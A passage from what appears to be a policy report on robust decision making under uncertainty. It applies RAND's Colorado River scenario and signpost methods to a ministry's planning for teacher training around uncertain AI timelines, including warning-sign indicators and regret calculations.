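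In robust decision making, planners start with a plan and search for the conditions in which it fails. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed the method for problems where forecasts are weakest. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) suggest that planners ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. They recommend using hundreds to millions of computer-generated scenarios to find a robust plan, meaning one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. Readers are unlikely to adopt the middle one of a million scenarios as the forecast, because they don't read them one by one.

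Lempert (2016) describes the steps in *Modeling Uncertainty in IAV*, a talk to researchers who model the effects of climate change. Analysts run a plan through a computer model of thousands of futures and mark the ones in which it misses its goals. They then use software to look for a few conditions that the failures have in common. Those conditions become the scenarios, which the analysts use to improve the plan before testing it again.

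His main example is the Colorado River. The US Bureau of Reclamation, working with seven states and other water users, wanted to know whether supply would meet demand over the next 50 years. The analysts tested the existing management plan in 24,000 futures, which combined 1,000 climate projections with different levels of demand and different behaviour by future decision-makers. They judged the results on 26 measures, including water supply, energy and recreation. Whether the plan failed depended mainly on the river's average flow over the 50 years and on its driest eight-year period.

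The analysis produced four scenarios. In "Business as Usual", the current plan does best. In two "Adaptive" scenarios, planners can cope by adding measures as conditions change. In "Transformative", even those measures fail, and the region may need much bigger changes. Each scenario is named for the response it requires. A planner might still see the adaptive scenarios as the sensible compromise, but she already knows from the analysis where adaptive plans fail.

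Lempert uses probabilities only at the end, to show how likely each scenario would have to be before a different plan became the best choice. People who disagree about the exact figure may then find that they agree about what to do. The 20 per cent threshold in the teacher-training table is a very small example of this. Forecasters who give the short branch 24, 40 or 45 per cent would all prepare now, and only someone who puts it below 20 per cent has a reason to object.

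No model of AI progress is as trusted as water managers' models of rivers. That may matter less than it seems, because the Colorado analysts used a model the Bureau already had. A ministry could likewise use its own model of teacher numbers and training places, with the year AI arrives as one uncertain input among several. It might find that its plan for 2035 fails if AI arrives before 2032, or if a third of teachers drop out of the courses. In that case, arguing about whether AI will arrive in 2035 or 2041 would not help, and the ministry would do better to look into the dropout rate.

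This is the most expensive method here. It needs a working model, people who can run it thousands of times, and officials willing to discuss the results over several rounds. A federal agency and seven states could afford that for a river. A national ministry could probably afford a smaller version, but a single school district could not.

Analysts can reduce the analysis needed by choosing a few futures well. In a study of power and water projects in Africa, analysts had 121 climate projections for seven river basins and picked six for detailed work. They wanted projections of extreme rainfall in each basin, but also one near the average of all 121. The set kept a middle projection, and the others were there to stress-test the plans.

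### Warning signs

According to Lempert, someone at a public meeting asked the head of planning at Southern California's main water supplier whether he trusted the climate models. He said he didn't necessarily trust the models but did trust the agency's contingency plans. A contingency plan is useful only if people know when to use it, so they have to decide in advance which signs to watch for.

Lempert shows how this could work on the Colorado River, using a RAND study by Bloom. Planners first prepare for river flows below the historical average. This requires no new measures by 2020, but enough to provide 1.9 million acre-feet of water a year by 2030 and 3.1 million by 2040. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land one foot deep.) They also watch the river's flow, the reservoir levels and the latest climate predictions. If these look bad enough after 2040, they switch to preparing for a harsher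 scenario. Both paths are the same until 2040, so planners don't have to decide at the start which scenario will come true.

The appliedAI Institute has a similar list for AI, with eight events that would make it reconsider its probabilities. Five point to Accelerated Pace, such as a sudden gain in the reliability of AI agents or 50,000 humanoid robots at work in businesses. Two others, a major safety accident and persistent failures that developers cannot fix, point to Plateau. The effect of the eighth, a conflict over chip supplies, would depend on the circumstances. None of the eight points to Continued Pace, the middle branch. This makes sense for a branch that extends the current trend, but an official who simply waits for one of these events will keep planning for the middle by default.

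She could instead set a test that the middle branch has to pass. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 8. The ministry could agree now that growth by a factor of less than 2 in a year counts as slow, more than 5 as fast, and only a result in between as continued progress. These limits are invented, and people could argue about them, but they would do so before they knew the result.

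The institute uses SWE-bench, a test of whether AI can fix real software problems, as evidence about both how reliable AI agents are and how far AI can automate research. A higher score can then look like two separate signs of faster progress. Tracking these signs also takes staff. The institute uses AI to scan for new developments every month, has experts check the results, and promises to review the evidence within two weeks of a major event. Most ministries could not do this themselves, but they could follow the institute's updates and choose two or three signs that matter for their plans.

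The regret table puts an upper limit on the value of a warning sign. If the official could learn from a perfectly reliable sign which branch she was in before committing any money, she could choose the best plan for that branch. Her expected loss would be 0.244 × 2 + 0.451 × 1 + 0.305 × 0, or about 0.9, compared with 3.1 for preparing now. A warning sign could therefore reduce her expected loss by at most 2.1.

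In practice, the sign may come too late. If AI is three years away and training the teachers takes six, the official who waits for proof ends up with the loss of 14 in the bottom row. She most needs a warning in the short branch, but has the least time there to act on it. She can partly solve this by starting the slow work now, since designing the courses and finding people to teach them takes years. Booking the rooms and releasing teachers from their classes takes a few months and can wait for a sign.
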